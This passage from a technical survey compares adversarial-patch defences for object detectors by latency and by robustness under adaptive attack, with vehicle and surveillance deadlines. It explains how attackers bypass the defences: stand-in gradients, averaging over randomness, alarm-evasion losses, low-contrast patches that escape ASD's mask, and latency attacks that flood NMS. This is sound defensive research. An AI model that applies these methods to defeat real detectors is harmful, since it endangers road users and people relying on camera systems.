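The discrepancy is about 6%, too small to affect the comparison between AdROD-I and AdROD-II. But it is twice the 3% that the tracker adds, so the frame rates can't confirm such a small overhead. The same caution applies to ASD's 0.8 ms, which is less than 4% of the detector's time. A difference this small is credible only if the same program times both versions on the same machine, preferably in alternation, and reports the spread between runs.

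### What a timing report should contain

Most of these problems would disappear if papers gave a few more details. A useful report would include at least the following:

1. **The hardware and software.** This means the CPU and GPU, the power setting of an embedded computer, the numerical precision, and whether the code is the original or a new version. The report should also say which steps run on the CPU.
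2. **The full pipeline with one image at a time.** The clock should start when the program receives the image and stop when it outputs the final boxes, after the GPU has finished. This includes resizing, copying, cleaning, all detector passes, NMS and merging. Batched throughput can appear separately.
3. **The undefended detector on the same machine.** Times in milliseconds for the detector and for each added stage let readers calculate the slowdown for a different detector. The image size and the number of passes belong here too.
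4. **The median and the 99th percentile.** The median is the time that half the frames stay within, and the 99th percentile is the time that 99% stay within. Both should come from several thousand frames after warm-up, since 1,000 frames leave only ten above the 99th percentile.
5. **Separate figures for clean and attacked video.** For on-demand defences, the report also needs the false-alarm rate and the longest time the program can take.

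Suppose an on-demand defence takes 16 ms without an alarm and 200 ms with one. If 2% of frames raise the alarm, the mean is 19.7 ms and the median 16 ms, but the 99th percentile is 200 ms. If only 0.5% do, the median and the 99th percentile are both 16 ms, so neither reveals the slow frames, and only a separate test on attacked video would show them.

Mu's test of ADAV comes fairly close to this standard. Mu names the GPU, processes one frame at a time, includes the undefended detector, and separates clean from attacked video. However, Mu reports averages instead of percentiles, which hides the slow frames after false alarms. Feng and colleagues also separate clean from attacked images, and they test several detectors on one GPU. For a developer choosing between LGS and SAC, their table is a better starting point than figures from two different papers, but the developer would still need to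 test both defenses on the intended computer to know which is faster there.

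## Whether the gain survives an attacker who knows the defence

SAC, which uses a small network to find patches and blank them out, took 44 ms per image in the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues placed it in front of an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN and optimised a patch against the combination, AP50 was 55.46%. The detector scores the same 55.46% without SAC, so the extra time gained nothing against this attack. The main results in the benchmark come from patches optimised against the detector alone, and an attacker who also knows the cleaning stage may do much more damage. (Certified defences don't need adaptive tests for the attacks they cover, because the proof holds for every attack in the stated class.)

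### How an adaptive attack works

Let g be the cleaning stage and f the detector, so the defended system computes f(g(x)) for an image x. To improve a patch, the attacker needs the gradient of the whole expression. If every step in g is smooth, the attacker can calculate this gradient with ordinary training software and use it directly.

Many cleaning stages contain a step that makes the gradient useless. FD-JPEG, for example, rounds the strength of most wave patterns to a multiple of 30. Strengths of 61 and 62 both become 60, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell which change would help. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, get around this with a stand-in gradient. The attacker runs the real cleaning stage on the image, but calculates the gradient as if the stage had changed nothing:

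∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), at z = g(x)

This approximation is reasonable when the cleaned image is close to the original. Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but the attack usually still makes progress over many steps.

Random defences need a different method, because a gradient calculated for one random choice may not suit the next. The attacker can average over n random versions of the system, f₁ to fₙ:

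gradient ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇fᵢ(x)

A defence that searches for patches also gives the attacker a second task. The patch has to fool the detector and avoid triggering the search. The attacker can add a term for this to the loss:

L = L_hide + w × L_alarm

L_hide falls as the detector loses confidence in the object, L_alarm falls as the defence reacts less to the patch, and w sets the balance between them.

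### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can fail because the defence is robust or because the attacker's gradients are poor. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers that claimed, without proof, to resist attackers with full knowledge of the defence. Seven relied on making gradients hard to use. With better gradients, the researchers defeated six completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, which leaves the gradients intact.

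They list several signs that an attack has failed for this reason:

- An attack that takes one step succeeds more often than one that takes many.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- Allowing larger changes to the image doesn't raise the success rate, or unlimited changes still don't bring it to 100%.
- Random guessing finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.

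In all these cases, an attacker with more knowledge or freedom does worse than one with less. This shouldn't happen, because the stronger attacker could always use the weaker attack.

An adaptive test can be too weak to reveal that a defence fails. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to defeat thirteen more defences, at least in part, although nearly all of the developers had run their own adaptive tests. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. A developer should therefore always test the adversarially trained detector by itself before adding a cleaning stage.

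### Cleaning stages on an adversarially trained detector

Zhang and colleagues include this comparison. The table gives AP50 (%) for people, with every attack adapted to the defence. The APE defence limits extreme values inside the detector instead of cleaning the image.

| Added to adversarial training | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 | 39.59 |
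| SAC | 55.46 | 9.01 | 26.05 | 40.98 |
| Jedi | 72.04 | 30.17 | 28.59 | 40.65 |
| APE | 58.28 | 41.96 | 35.64 | 41.98 |
| LGS | 63.27 | 35.41 | 44.63 | 44.10 |
| NAPGuard | 82.13 | 36.84 | 27.57 | 41.31 |
| ASD, four copies | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 | 54.64 |

ASD scores highest against all four attacks. Its lead over the next best defence ranges from 6 points against AdvPatch, the printed board, to 25 against the AdvTexture clothing. NAPGuard is almost as good as ASD against AdvPatch, but slightly worse than no cleaning against AdvTexture, which has no compact patch for NAPGuard to find.

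Adding SAC to the adversarially trained detector leaves its scores against AdvPatch and on clean photographs unchanged to two decimal places. SAC most likely detected no patch in any of the images. It did help an ordinary Faster R-CNN, raising AP50 from 36.99% to 57.72% under an adaptive AdvPatch attack. Patches optimised against an adversarially trained detector look different, and SAC may not detect them.

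The attacks on the older defences may also have been too weak. Zhang and colleagues used the stand-in gradient for SAC, Jedi and FD-JPEG. An attacker can use this gradient to fool the detector, but not to keep SAC's segmentation network from finding the patch. Zheng and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack that SAC's developers had published, and found SAC easy to bypass. ASD faced three attacks designed for it, so the comparison probably doesn't favour ASD unfairly.

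The effect of LGS depends heavily on the detector. Against AdvPatch, it raised AP50 by almost 8 points on the adversarially trained detector but lowered it by 12 on the ordinary one, from 36.99% to 24.76%. The ordinary detector is probably vulnerable to smooth patches that LGS does not alter. Such patches should also work on the undefended detector, so its true worst case may be closer to 25% than 37%. The baseline figures therefore also depend on how well the attacker optimised the patch.

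*PBCAT* reports nearly identical results for these defences on an ordinary Faster R-CNN, including 24.1% for LGS. The two papers acknowledge the same research grant, so this is probably not an independent check.

### Why ASD depends on adversarial training

ASD blurs the image wherever the wavelet details exceed a threshold. Gradients pass through the blur without difficulty, but a small change to a pixel usually leaves the mask exactly as it was, so the gradient doesn't show how to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried three versions of AdvPatch:

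1. The direct attack uses the gradient through the blur and the detector.
2. The loss attack adds a penalty on strong wavelet details at every level, with a fixed weight of 1.
3. The range attack keeps every pixel value in the patch between 0.415 and 0.585, so the contrast never exceeds ASD's basic threshold of θ = 0.17.

The table gives AP50 in per cent for the full version of ASD with four copies.

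| Attack | ASD on an ordinary detector | ASD on an adversarially trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Patch made for the undefended detector | 83.75 | 93.21 |
| Direct | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| Loss | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Range | 58.78 | 92.71 |

Limiting the patch's contrast is by far the attacker's best strategy against the ordinary detector, lowering AP50 by 25 points compared with an unadapted patch. The same limit makes the patch nearly harmless against the adversarially trained detector.

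A short calculation shows why the range attack escapes the mask. Suppose every pixel in the patch differs from mid-grey by at most ε, and let a, b, c and d be these differences in a block of 2 × 2 pixels. The Haar transform preserves the sum of the squares:

A² + (D^h)² + (D^v)² + (D^d)² = a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 4ε²

The combined intensity F of the three details therefore can't exceed 2ε, and neither can the approximation A. The next level starts from values of up to 2ε, so its intensity can't exceed 4ε. In general,

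F_i ≤ 2^i ε

at level i. ASD's threshold at that level is 2^(i−1)θ. If ε is θ/2, the limit and the threshold are equal at every level, so no block inside the patch can exceed the threshold.

For the same reason, ASD usually misses the faint noise used in adversarial training, but the trained detector tolerates it. A patch needs stronger contrasts to fool that detector. Zhang and colleagues found that patches optimised against it had stronger details than ordinary images at all six scales, not just the five finest. An attacker therefore has to choose between a faint pattern that the detector resists and a strong one that ASD blurs. This explains why the combination scores about 30 points higher than either part alone.

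Zhang and colleagues show that small pixel changes produce small wavelet details, but their argument is not a full proof because it also assumes the reverse, which is not true in general. For example, a plain black square has no details inside it, even if it covers something white. ASD also converts the image to greyscale before it looks for details. The usual conversion formula gives pure red the same brightness as green at about half strength, so a chequerboard of the two would have no greyscale details, although its red values alternate between 0 and 255.

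The loss attack could have found such a pattern, since its penalty depends on the greyscale details. But none of the three attacks held the brightness constant and let the colours vary freely. An attack that did so would be a useful further test. It might succeed on a screen but work less well in print, because two printed colours that are equally bright under one light may not be under another.

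There is also a gap between the perturbations the detector trained on and those ASD can catch. The range attack allows pixels to differ from mid-grey by about 22/255, nearly three times the training limit. The score of 92.71% suggests that, for AdvPatch, the detector's tolerance extends well into this gap. Clothing is harder to judge because scores for the three attacks are available only for AdvPatch. Against AdvCaT, the low-contrast camouflage, the combination reaches only 54.64%.

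### Why slow defences hold up in the benchmark

Zheng and colleagues also tested the benchmark's cleaning stages with adaptive attacks. PAD, which takes about 30 seconds per image, was largely unaffected. DIFFender, which takes 12 seconds, held up better than NutNet, which takes 71 ms. Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences are relatively robust if they use a complex or random model, or if they look for a property that effective patches generally share.

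Robustness did not depend on run time alone. LGS took 832 ms per image but was easy to bypass with a smoother patch, while Zmask took half as long and was among the more robust defences. Zheng and colleagues argue that an attacker who suppresses the strong activations that Zmask detects, or the high entropy that Jedi detects, also makes the patch worse at fooling the detector.

A defence that an attacker can bypass may still be useful if the bypass weakens the attack enough, as results from Wu and colleagues illustrate. They made a smoother version of the SysAdv patch for stop signs, which LGS failed to stop. The smooth patch succeeded in 37.5% of frames against an undefended detector and 41.4% against one with LGS. The ordinary patch succeeded in 72.8% of frames without a defence and 52.1% with LGS, so an attacker facing LGS would still do better with the ordinary patch.

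PAD and DIFFender may be robust because large models recognise patches that small ones miss, or only because they are harder to attack using gradients. PAD relies on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), and Zheng and colleagues could not compute gradients through it. Their attack instead required the patch to resemble its surroundings in meaning and appearance. This restriction probably also makes the patch less effective against the detector, so the attack could fail even if PAD were easy to fool.

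For DIFFender, they repeated the adaptive attack that its developers had published. The diffusion model's random choices make the attack harder to optimise. Exact gradients through the model take a great deal of time and memory, so attackers often use the stand-in gradient instead, as *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains. The stand-in suits a stage that removes faint noise, but DIFFender repaints the patch entirely. The patch's original pixels then hardly affect the detector, yet the stand-in gradient treats them as if they were still there. A better attack would probably try to stop DIFFender from locating the patch.

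The evidence favours the gradient-based explanation but doesn't settle the matter. Untraceable steps and randomness are two of the causes behind the failed defences that Athalye and colleagues studied. PAD's mistakes with printed patches also suggest that its large model doesn't recognise patches especially well.

An attack that doesn't use gradients would test PAD better. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes one that uses only the detector's scores. It learns which positions in the image are promising, tries small random changes to the patch there, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. By the paper's own strict criterion, the attack hid the object in 77.5% of cases. If attacks of this kind beat PAD where Zheng and colleagues' attacks failed, PAD's apparent robustness would come from having gradients that don't help an attacker.

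Such a test takes a long time on a slow defence. If an attack needed 10,000 trials, running PAD would take about 83 hours, compared with 12 minutes for NutNet. The delay deters some attackers, but they need to run the attack only once to make a patch that may work on many cameras, whereas the operator spends 30 seconds on every frame. The delay also deters researchers, so if nobody has broken a slow defence, that is weaker evidence of robustness than it would be for a fast one.

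### AdROD against informed attackers

AdROD-I generates new random detectors for every frame, so even an attacker who fully knows the defence has to optimise the patch against substitute detectors. The adaptive attack by Wu and colleagues optimises one patch against the original detector and S generated ones, averaging the loss over all of them. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. S does not apply when the attacker knows only the original detector, because the attacker then has no generated detectors to use.

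| What the attacker has | S | ASR, undefended | ASR, AdROD-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector only | – | 72.8 | 19.5 |
| Also weights generated earlier | 2 | 62.5 | 24.1 |
| Also weights generated earlier | 10 | 32.6 | 18.4 |
| Original detector and the generator | 2 | 62.1 | 25.7 |
| Original detector and the generator | 10 | 22.2 | 15.3 |
| Everything | 2 | 62.8 | 24.5 |
| Everything | 10 | 23.4 | 16.9 |

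The worst result for AdROD-I is 25.7%, about six points higher than when the attacker doesn't know the defence. If this test used the same 256 stop-sign images as the main comparison, the increase is about 16 images. The three results with S = 2 differ by only a few images, which could easily be chance.

AdROD-I finds an attacked sign from disagreement among the generated detectors, so Wu and colleagues then added a term to the attack that makes those detectors agree about the sign. They tried six weights for this term, from 0.1 to 100. All six gave a lower ASR than the attack without the term, and large weights also weakened the patch against the undefended detector.

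These results are encouraging, but they show some signs of a poorly optimised attack. An attacker who uses ten generated detectors knows more about the defence than one who uses two, yet produces a weaker patch. That patch is even weaker than the one made without any knowledge of AdROD. The attacker also optimises against the undefended detector, but the ASR there falls from 72.8% to between 22% and 33%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding one patch that fools many detectors. Part of the difficulty may lie in the optimisation itself, in which case more steps or a different step size could produce a stronger patch.

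The patches made with S = 10 are weak, but they lose less of their strength against AdROD-I than the other patches do. With the generator, their ASR on AdROD-I is 69% of their ASR on the undefended detector, compared with 41% for S = 2 and 27% for the patch made without knowledge of AdROD. (The detectors may miss some of the signs even without a patch, which would raise the ratio for weak patches.) An attacker who could restore the patch's original strength while keeping the 69% ratio would succeed in about half of the frames. Nobody has shown that this is possible, but it is a good reason to treat 25.7% as a lower limit on the worst case.

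The tests also apparently cover only one attack on one kind of object, since the baseline figures match those for SysAdv on stop signs. They don't cover AdROD-II, the on-demand mode, where an attacker would probably target the tracker. Because AdROD-II ignores gaps shorter than three frames, a pattern that hid the sign in two of every three frames would never start the generated detectors. An attacker might be able to produce this pattern with a projector or a screen, though not with a printed patch.

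### Robustness per millisecond under adaptive attack

The table compares each defence's gain against attackers who don't know about it and attackers who do. For ASD, the gain is the increase in AP50 over the same detector without ASD. For AdROD-I, it is the reduction in ASR, using the strongest patch in the tests for each system. The added time is 34.3 ms for ASD with four copies and about 182 ms for AdROD-I on a Jetson AGX Xavier.

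| Defence and attack | Gain, unaware attacker (points) | Gain, aware attacker (points) | Points per ms, unaware | Points per ms, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASD on an ordinary detector, AdvPatch | 46.8 | 21.8 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| ASD on an adversarially trained detector, AdvTexture | 1.0 | 41.0 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| AdROD-I, SysAdv | 53.3 | 47.1 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

On an ordinary detector, ASD loses more than half its benefit once the attacker knows about it. On the adversarially trained detector, ASD helps more when the attacker knows about it. That detector already scores 99.01% on videos of AdvTexture clothing designed for an undefended detector, so ASD can add almost nothing. ASD makes a large difference there only when the attacker optimises the clothing against the whole system. That adaptive test used rendered figures instead of videos, so the two gains are only roughly comparable. If adversarial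 training is in place, an operator who expects only ready-made patterns could therefore leave out ASD and save 34.3 ms. AdROD-I's benefit hardly changes when the attacker knows about it, but its adaptive figure is the least certain of the three.

The size of the gain depends as much on the baseline as on the attacker. ASD's gains above are relative to a detector trained on pixel noise. Compared with the patch-trained Faster R-CNN in *PBCAT*, which has no added latency, ASD with four copies is about 10 points better against AdvPatch and AdvTexture and 2 points worse against AdvCaT. Against AdvPatch, that is about 0.3 points per millisecond, a third of the 0.95 it gains over the noise-trained detector. ASD with a single copy cleaned to three levels scores 78.91% against AdvPatch, barely more than PBCAT's 77.6% with no cleaning. The two methods might work well together, since ASD doesn't require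 retraining the detector, but neither paper tests the combination.

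## How much delay a deployed system can afford

Full ASD, which runs the detector on four copies of each image, adds about 34 ms per frame. AdROD-I, the always-on mode with ten generated detectors, adds about 182 ms on a Jetson. Whether a system can tolerate either delay depends on the consequences of late detections. A vehicle keeps moving while it waits for them, whereas a surveillance system may only need to alert a guard, who takes much longer to respond than either defense takes to run.

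### Where the 100 ms deadline comes from

Wu and colleagues compare AdROD-II's average latency under attack with a 100 ms deadline for perception, citing *The Architectural Implications of Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). Lin and colleagues argue that an autonomous vehicle should react faster than a human driver, whose fastest possible action takes 100 to 150 ms. The vehicle should therefore process the traffic situation within 100 ms, and do so at least once every 100 ms.

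This limit covers the whole chain from camera image to driving decision. In the system that Lin and colleagues built, a detector finds objects while another program works out the vehicle's position. A tracker then follows the moving objects, a fusion step puts everything into the same 3D coordinates, and a motion planner chooses the path. AdROD-II averages 13.9 FPS under attack, or 72 ms per frame, which would leave 28 ms for everything after detection.

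Lin and colleagues also apply the limit to the slowest frames, up to the 99.99th percentile or even the worst case, while Wu and colleagues apply it to an average. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for vehicle computers, uses the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical tasks. A system that just meets this standard at 10 FPS could still deliver a late frame every 100 seconds on average.

*Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that the delay of a YOLOv3 detector reached almost 4 seconds when it ran alongside other perception programs. In the worst case, the combined output of the detector and the other programs was more than 10 seconds late. Much of the variation came from the software that passes messages between the programs. A defence that takes 57 ms on an otherwise idle GPU may therefore take far longer in a car.

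*Isolation-aware Scheduling Framework for DNN-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving System on Tile-based Accelerators* (2026) tests deadlines of 80 to 100 ms and concludes that keeping latency stable and within the deadline matters more than reducing it further. By that standard, a defence that always takes 57 ms is easier to accommodate than one that usually takes 15 ms but occasionally takes 197 ms.

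The 100 ms limit is a target for reacting faster than any human driver. Lin and colleagues quote figures showing that a typical driver needs 0.96 seconds to release the accelerator and 2.2 seconds to reach full braking. Many situations allow more than 100 ms, so a vehicle that misses the target won't necessarily crash.

Some systems, however, can tolerate very little additional delay. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) added delays to a simulated car whose network turned camera images directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 91% of its routes and collided in at most 25% of runs. Collisions rose sharply at 150 ms. At 200 ms, the car completed at most 8% of its routes and collided in at least 83% of runs.

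Each configuration had only 12 runs. At delays of 100 ms or more, the car also received new commands less often, so the test doesn't separate the effect of late commands from that of infrequent ones. The results are still a clear warning for systems that steer by the network's output, because a car that steers from old images can drift out of its lane. A car that only has to brake for a sign can tolerate more delay.

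### Delay as distance

Weng and Yun give the stopping distance as

d_stop = v² / (2a) + vL

where v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and L the delay between sensing and acting. The second term is the distance the car covers before it responds. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 m/s, the delays discussed so far correspond to the following distances:

| Source of delay | Delay (ms) | Distance at 40 km/h (m) |
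|---|---|---|
| ASD with one cleaned copy, added time | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| ASD with four copies, added time | 34 | 0.4 |
| Deadline proposed by Lin and colleagues | 100 | 1.1 |
| Three-frame wait at 20 Hz | 150 | 1.7 |
| AdROD-I on a Jetson, added time | 182 | 2.0 |
| DIFFender, cleaning time | 12,240 | 136 |

A car travelling at 40 km/h and decelerating at 4 m/s² stops in 15.4 m. The delay from full ASD adds less than 3% to that distance, but DIFFender is too slow for this use.

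*COLA* (2023) gives an example from commercial autonomous vehicles. A vehicle travelling at 5.6 m/s with an average latency of 164 ms can avoid an obstacle 5 m away, but in the slowest cases, when latency is 740 ms, the obstacle must be at least 8.3 m away. Both distances imply braking at about 3.8 m/s², close to the value used here.

*COLA* also points out that the permissible latency depends on the driving situation. Rearranging the formula gives the longest delay that still lets the car stop in time for an object that comes into view at a distance D:

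L_max = (D − v² / (2a)) / v

For a = 4 m/s², the results are:

| Speed | Object appears at 17 m | At 20 m | At 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2.4 s | 2.9 s | 4.7 s |
| 30 km/h | 1.0 s | 1.4 s | 2.6 s |
| 40 km/h | 0.14 s | 0.41 s | 1.3 s |

These times have to cover delays in the camera, planner and brakes as well as the detector. The 34 ms that full ASD adds would take up a quarter of the time available when a person steps out 17 m ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, but less than 3% when the car is responding to a sign visible from 30 m.

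### Surveillance and throughput

For a surveillance camera that alerts a guard, a delay of a second or two would rarely matter. The number of cameras each GPU can serve matters more, because it determines how much hardware the operator has to buy. Suppose a building has 100 cameras and the operator analyses five frames per second from each, or 500 frames per second in total. The table uses the timings for ASD on an RTX 3080, processing one image at a time.

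| Defence | Throughput per GPU (FPS) | GPUs for 100 cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 44.4 | 12 |
| ASD, one cleaned copy | 42.9 | 12 |
| ASD, four copies | 17.6 | 29 |

In this example, one cleaned copy needs no extra hardware, but four copies more than double the hardware needed. The operator can't use fewer GPUs by accepting longer delays. With 20 GPUs, full ASD would process 352 frames per second, and the backlog would grow by 148 frames every second. After a minute, a new frame would wait about 25 seconds.

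A compromise would be to run full ASD on one frame in five and use a single cleaned copy for the rest. This averages 30 ms per frame and needs 15 GPUs, with no spare capacity. Full ASD would check anyone who stays in view for several seconds about once a second. The short deadline applies again if the camera directly controls something, such as a machine that must stop when a person comes near.

### A slow detector that sees the sign

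Wu and colleagues tested how delay affects safety in OpenCDA, a driving system connected to the CARLA simulator. A car approached a stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h and checked for it 20 times per second. Once the detector had found the sign in three frames within a short time, at least two of them consecutive, the car slowed to 5 km/h and then stopped before the line. They counted a stop as safe if the car stopped before the line, marginal if it stopped on the line or slightly beyond it, and missed if it never confirmed the sign.

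Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed, with or without AdROD. With an adversarial patch on the sign, the undefended car got rapidly worse at stopping as its speed increased. Neither AdROD mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed none, but AdROD-II, the on-demand mode, occasionally missed one because the sign appears in fewer frames, so the tracker has less chance to pick it up before the patch hides it.

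The researchers had adjusted the patch's brightness halfway towards that of its surroundings. A closer match weakened the attack, but the undefended car still missed more than half of its stops at 40 km/h with a 60% adjustment, and more than 10% with a full one. With either AdROD mode, the car missed no stops in these tests.

AdROD-II stopped the car slightly earlier than AdROD-I at 20 to 35 km/h. Once active, AdROD-II follows the sign continuously, while AdROD-I has to wait until its detectors disagree enough about the sign. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I stopped the car earlier, because the three-frame wait before AdROD-II starts its generated detectors took up more of the braking distance.

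To simulate a busy or slow computer, Wu and colleagues then reduced the perception rate but kept vehicle control at 20 Hz, with the car using the latest boxes between updates. The undefended car's failures depended much more on its speed than on the perception rate. At 20 to 30 km/h, both AdROD modes had almost no missed or marginal stops at any perception rate. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I missed no stops even at the lowest rates, but AdROD-II had more missed and marginal stops at 5 to 10 Hz.

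A rough calculation shows why AdROD-II needs frequent updates. If the patch takes effect before the car has confirmed the sign, AdROD-II recovers the sign in the third missed frame at the earliest and needs two more frames to confirm it. Confirmation therefore comes at least four frame intervals after the first miss. At 40 km/h, the car covers 2.2 m in that time at 20 Hz, but 8.9 m at 5 Hz. AdROD-I can confirm the sign in three successive frames, or two intervals, during which the car covers 4.4 m at 5 Hz.

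The 5 Hz results are the most relevant for AdROD-I, since it runs at 5.4 FPS on the Jetson. Running it at 20 Hz would require a processor almost four times as fast. In this scenario, a slow detector that detects the sign despite the patch is safer than a fast one that misses it. Running the detector more often doesn't help much if the patch hides the sign every time, as it did between 8 and 4 metres in the outdoor trial.

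This conclusion applies to one patch on a stationary sign at moderate speeds. The slower tests are described as updating detections less often, with no mention of extra delay for each result. A real Jetson would also deliver each set of boxes about 185 ms late, and a car at 40 km/h would travel another 2.1 m in that time. If a pedestrian steps out at close range, there is no time to wait for several slow frames. The car in OpenCDA also continued to adjust its controls 20 times per second and needed the slow detector only to find the sign, which helps explain why the results differ from Weng and Yun's.

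### Choosing a defence for a given deadline

These results suggest a simple procedure:

1. Work out the deadline for the most urgent situation the system has to handle, and subtract the time for everything other than detection.
2. Measure each defence on the intended computer while the other programs are running. Discard every defence that misses the deadline in the worst case.
3. Compare the remaining ones by how much they help against an attacker who knows the defence, how much accuracy they lose on clean images, and how likely an attack is.

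The comparison in step 3 can follow the earlier calculation for NutNet, with an added factor for harm. A defence is worthwhile if

p × h × G > (1 − p) × C

where p is the share of frames with an attack, G the accuracy it gains on those frames and C the accuracy it loses on the others. The factor h is the harm of an error during an attack divided by the harm of an ordinary error.

A 30 FPS camera leaves 33 ms between frames for detection. On the RTX 3080, ASD meets that limit with a single cleaned copy, which takes 23.3 ms. Four copies take 56.8 ms, which is too long unless stacking them reduces the time to the theoretically possible 25 ms.

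These times are presumably averages, however. If other programs on the GPU slowed execution by a factor of 1.5, as in the simulations by Zhao and Georgantas, a single copy would take 35 ms and miss the deadline. The detector without ASD would take 34 ms and also miss it, so the developer would need a faster GPU or a smaller detector before considering any defence.

If detection alone has 100 ms, both a single copy and four copies fit, even at 1.5 times their normal latency. The four copies are then the better choice for finding people. They score 6.5 points higher than the best single copy against AdvPatch, and Zhang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy on clean photographs of people. If the 100 ms must also cover tracking and planning, four slowed copies would take 85 ms and leave only 15 ms for those steps, compared with 65 ms for a single copy.

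A system that has to recognise many kinds of object also has to consider accuracy. Full ASD lowered average precision by 2.5 points on clean COCO images and raised AP50 by 32.5 points against AdvPatch. If errors during an attack are no more harmful than other errors, ASD is worthwhile when more than about 7% of frames contain an attack. If they are 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 0.08%. These thresholds are rough because the loss and the gain come from different datasets and different versions of average precision.

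AdROD-I misses a 100 ms deadline on the Jetson but was the safest option at 40 km/h in the simulation, so the deadline has to depend on the situation. A car at 40 km/h has about 1.3 seconds to react to a sign visible from 30 m, and AdROD-I needs about 0.6 seconds to process three frames. It is too slow when a person appears at 17 m. A vehicle could run a fast detector on every frame for sudden obstacles and AdROD-I on a second processor for signs, though nobody appears to have tested this arrangement.

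The vehicle could also use a map to decide when to run the stronger defence. Weng and Yun's simulated car switched to higher-resolution images within 5 m of a traffic light, which reduced red-light violations to 15, from 42 when it used low resolution throughout. A similar rule could start AdROD-I before every stop sign on the map. Unlike AdROD-II, this rule wouldn't depend on the detector seeing the sign first, but it wouldn't help with pedestrians or signs missing from the map.

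### Attacks that slow the detector

An attacker can also target the delay itself. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, showed how to fill an image with thousands of phantom objects, which are detections of things that don't exist. The phantoms slow down NMS. Filtering out boxes with low confidence takes time proportional to their number, but comparing every remaining box with every other takes time proportional to its square:

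T ≈ T_base for |C| ≤ N, and α|C|² for |C| > N

Here |C| is the number of boxes that enter NMS, N and α are constants that depend on the processor, and T_base is the fixed time for small numbers of boxes. In one ordinary image from the tests, 28 boxes entered NMS, which makes 378 pairs. In an attacked image, 24,000 boxes entered, which makes about 288 million pairs.

The attack raises the confidence of as many boxes as possible. Earlier attacks also tried to make the boxes small and keep them from overlapping, so that more of them survived NMS. Chen and colleagues found this largely unnecessary, because the time NMS takes depends mostly on how many boxes enter it and much less on how many survive. Their program divides the image into a grid and focuses on cells where it can still add phantom boxes. It can prepare 16 images in about three minutes.

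They measured the average time per image for a small YOLOv5 on four processors:

| Processor | Ordinary images (ms) | Attacked images (ms) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 | 54 | 3.4 |
| A10 | 14 | 52 | 3.7 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 11 | 62 | 5.6 |
| Jetson NX | 23 | 230 | 10 |

Under this attack, an undefended detector's throughput on the Jetson fell from 43.5 to 4.3 FPS. It fell to 12.3 FPS when only a quarter of the images were attacked. The undefended detector was therefore slower under attack than AdROD-I is on the Jetson AGX Xavier, and almost all the boxes it output were wrong.

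Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the detector and can change the pixels directly, which they admit may be impractical. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes two later attacks. DetStorm was designed for physical use and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. Groundswell raised the number of boxes entering NMS from 101 to about 19,000 while preserving the original detections, so an operator who monitors only accuracy could miss it.

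### Restoring the frame rate

A system can limit the number of boxes that enter NMS, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can't Slow me Down* that a high limit lets many phantom boxes through, while a low one may discard boxes around real people in a crowded scene. A system can also limit the processing time for each batch, but Chen and colleagues warn that if one attacked image uses up that time, the system may skip the other images in the batch.

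Wang and colleagues instead train the detector to produce fewer phantoms. They begin by calculating how many boxes the hardware can handle:

α|C|²/S + β|C|/B < T − T_backbone

S is the speed at which the GPU compares boxes, B is the rate at which it exchanges data with the CPU, and α and β are scaling factors. T is the time allowed per frame (33.3 ms at 30 FPS, for example), and T_backbone is the time the network takes before NMS. The squared term dominates on small embedded GPUs. On desktop GPUs, the main bottleneck is copying data between the GPU and the CPU, so a more powerful GPU doesn't remove the problem.

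Solving the condition for the number of boxes gives

|C| < (S/2α) × [√(β²/B² + 4α(T − T_backbone)/S) − β/B]

(The published solution has a minus sign in front of the time term and omits the final β/B. By that formula, allowing more time would reduce the permitted number of boxes.)

Wang and colleagues use a form of adversarial training. They noticed that phantoms appear more easily in the background than on real objects, so they use masks to keep much of the training noise off the objects and mainly in the background. They adjust the mask size to account for the hardware limit. Masks about 90% as large as the objects gave the best accuracy under attack on the VOC dataset. On a Jetson Orin NX, the detector ran at 43 FPS under attack, compared with 13 FPS before this training.

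The added protection takes no time per frame, but it does cost accuracy. The table gives mAP50 in per cent for a small YOLOv5.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, new training | Overload, ordinary training | Overload, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| COCO | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| BDD (driving) | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

The loss on clean VOC images is modest, but it is 16 points on driving scenes, which is a large loss for a car that may never face a latency attack.

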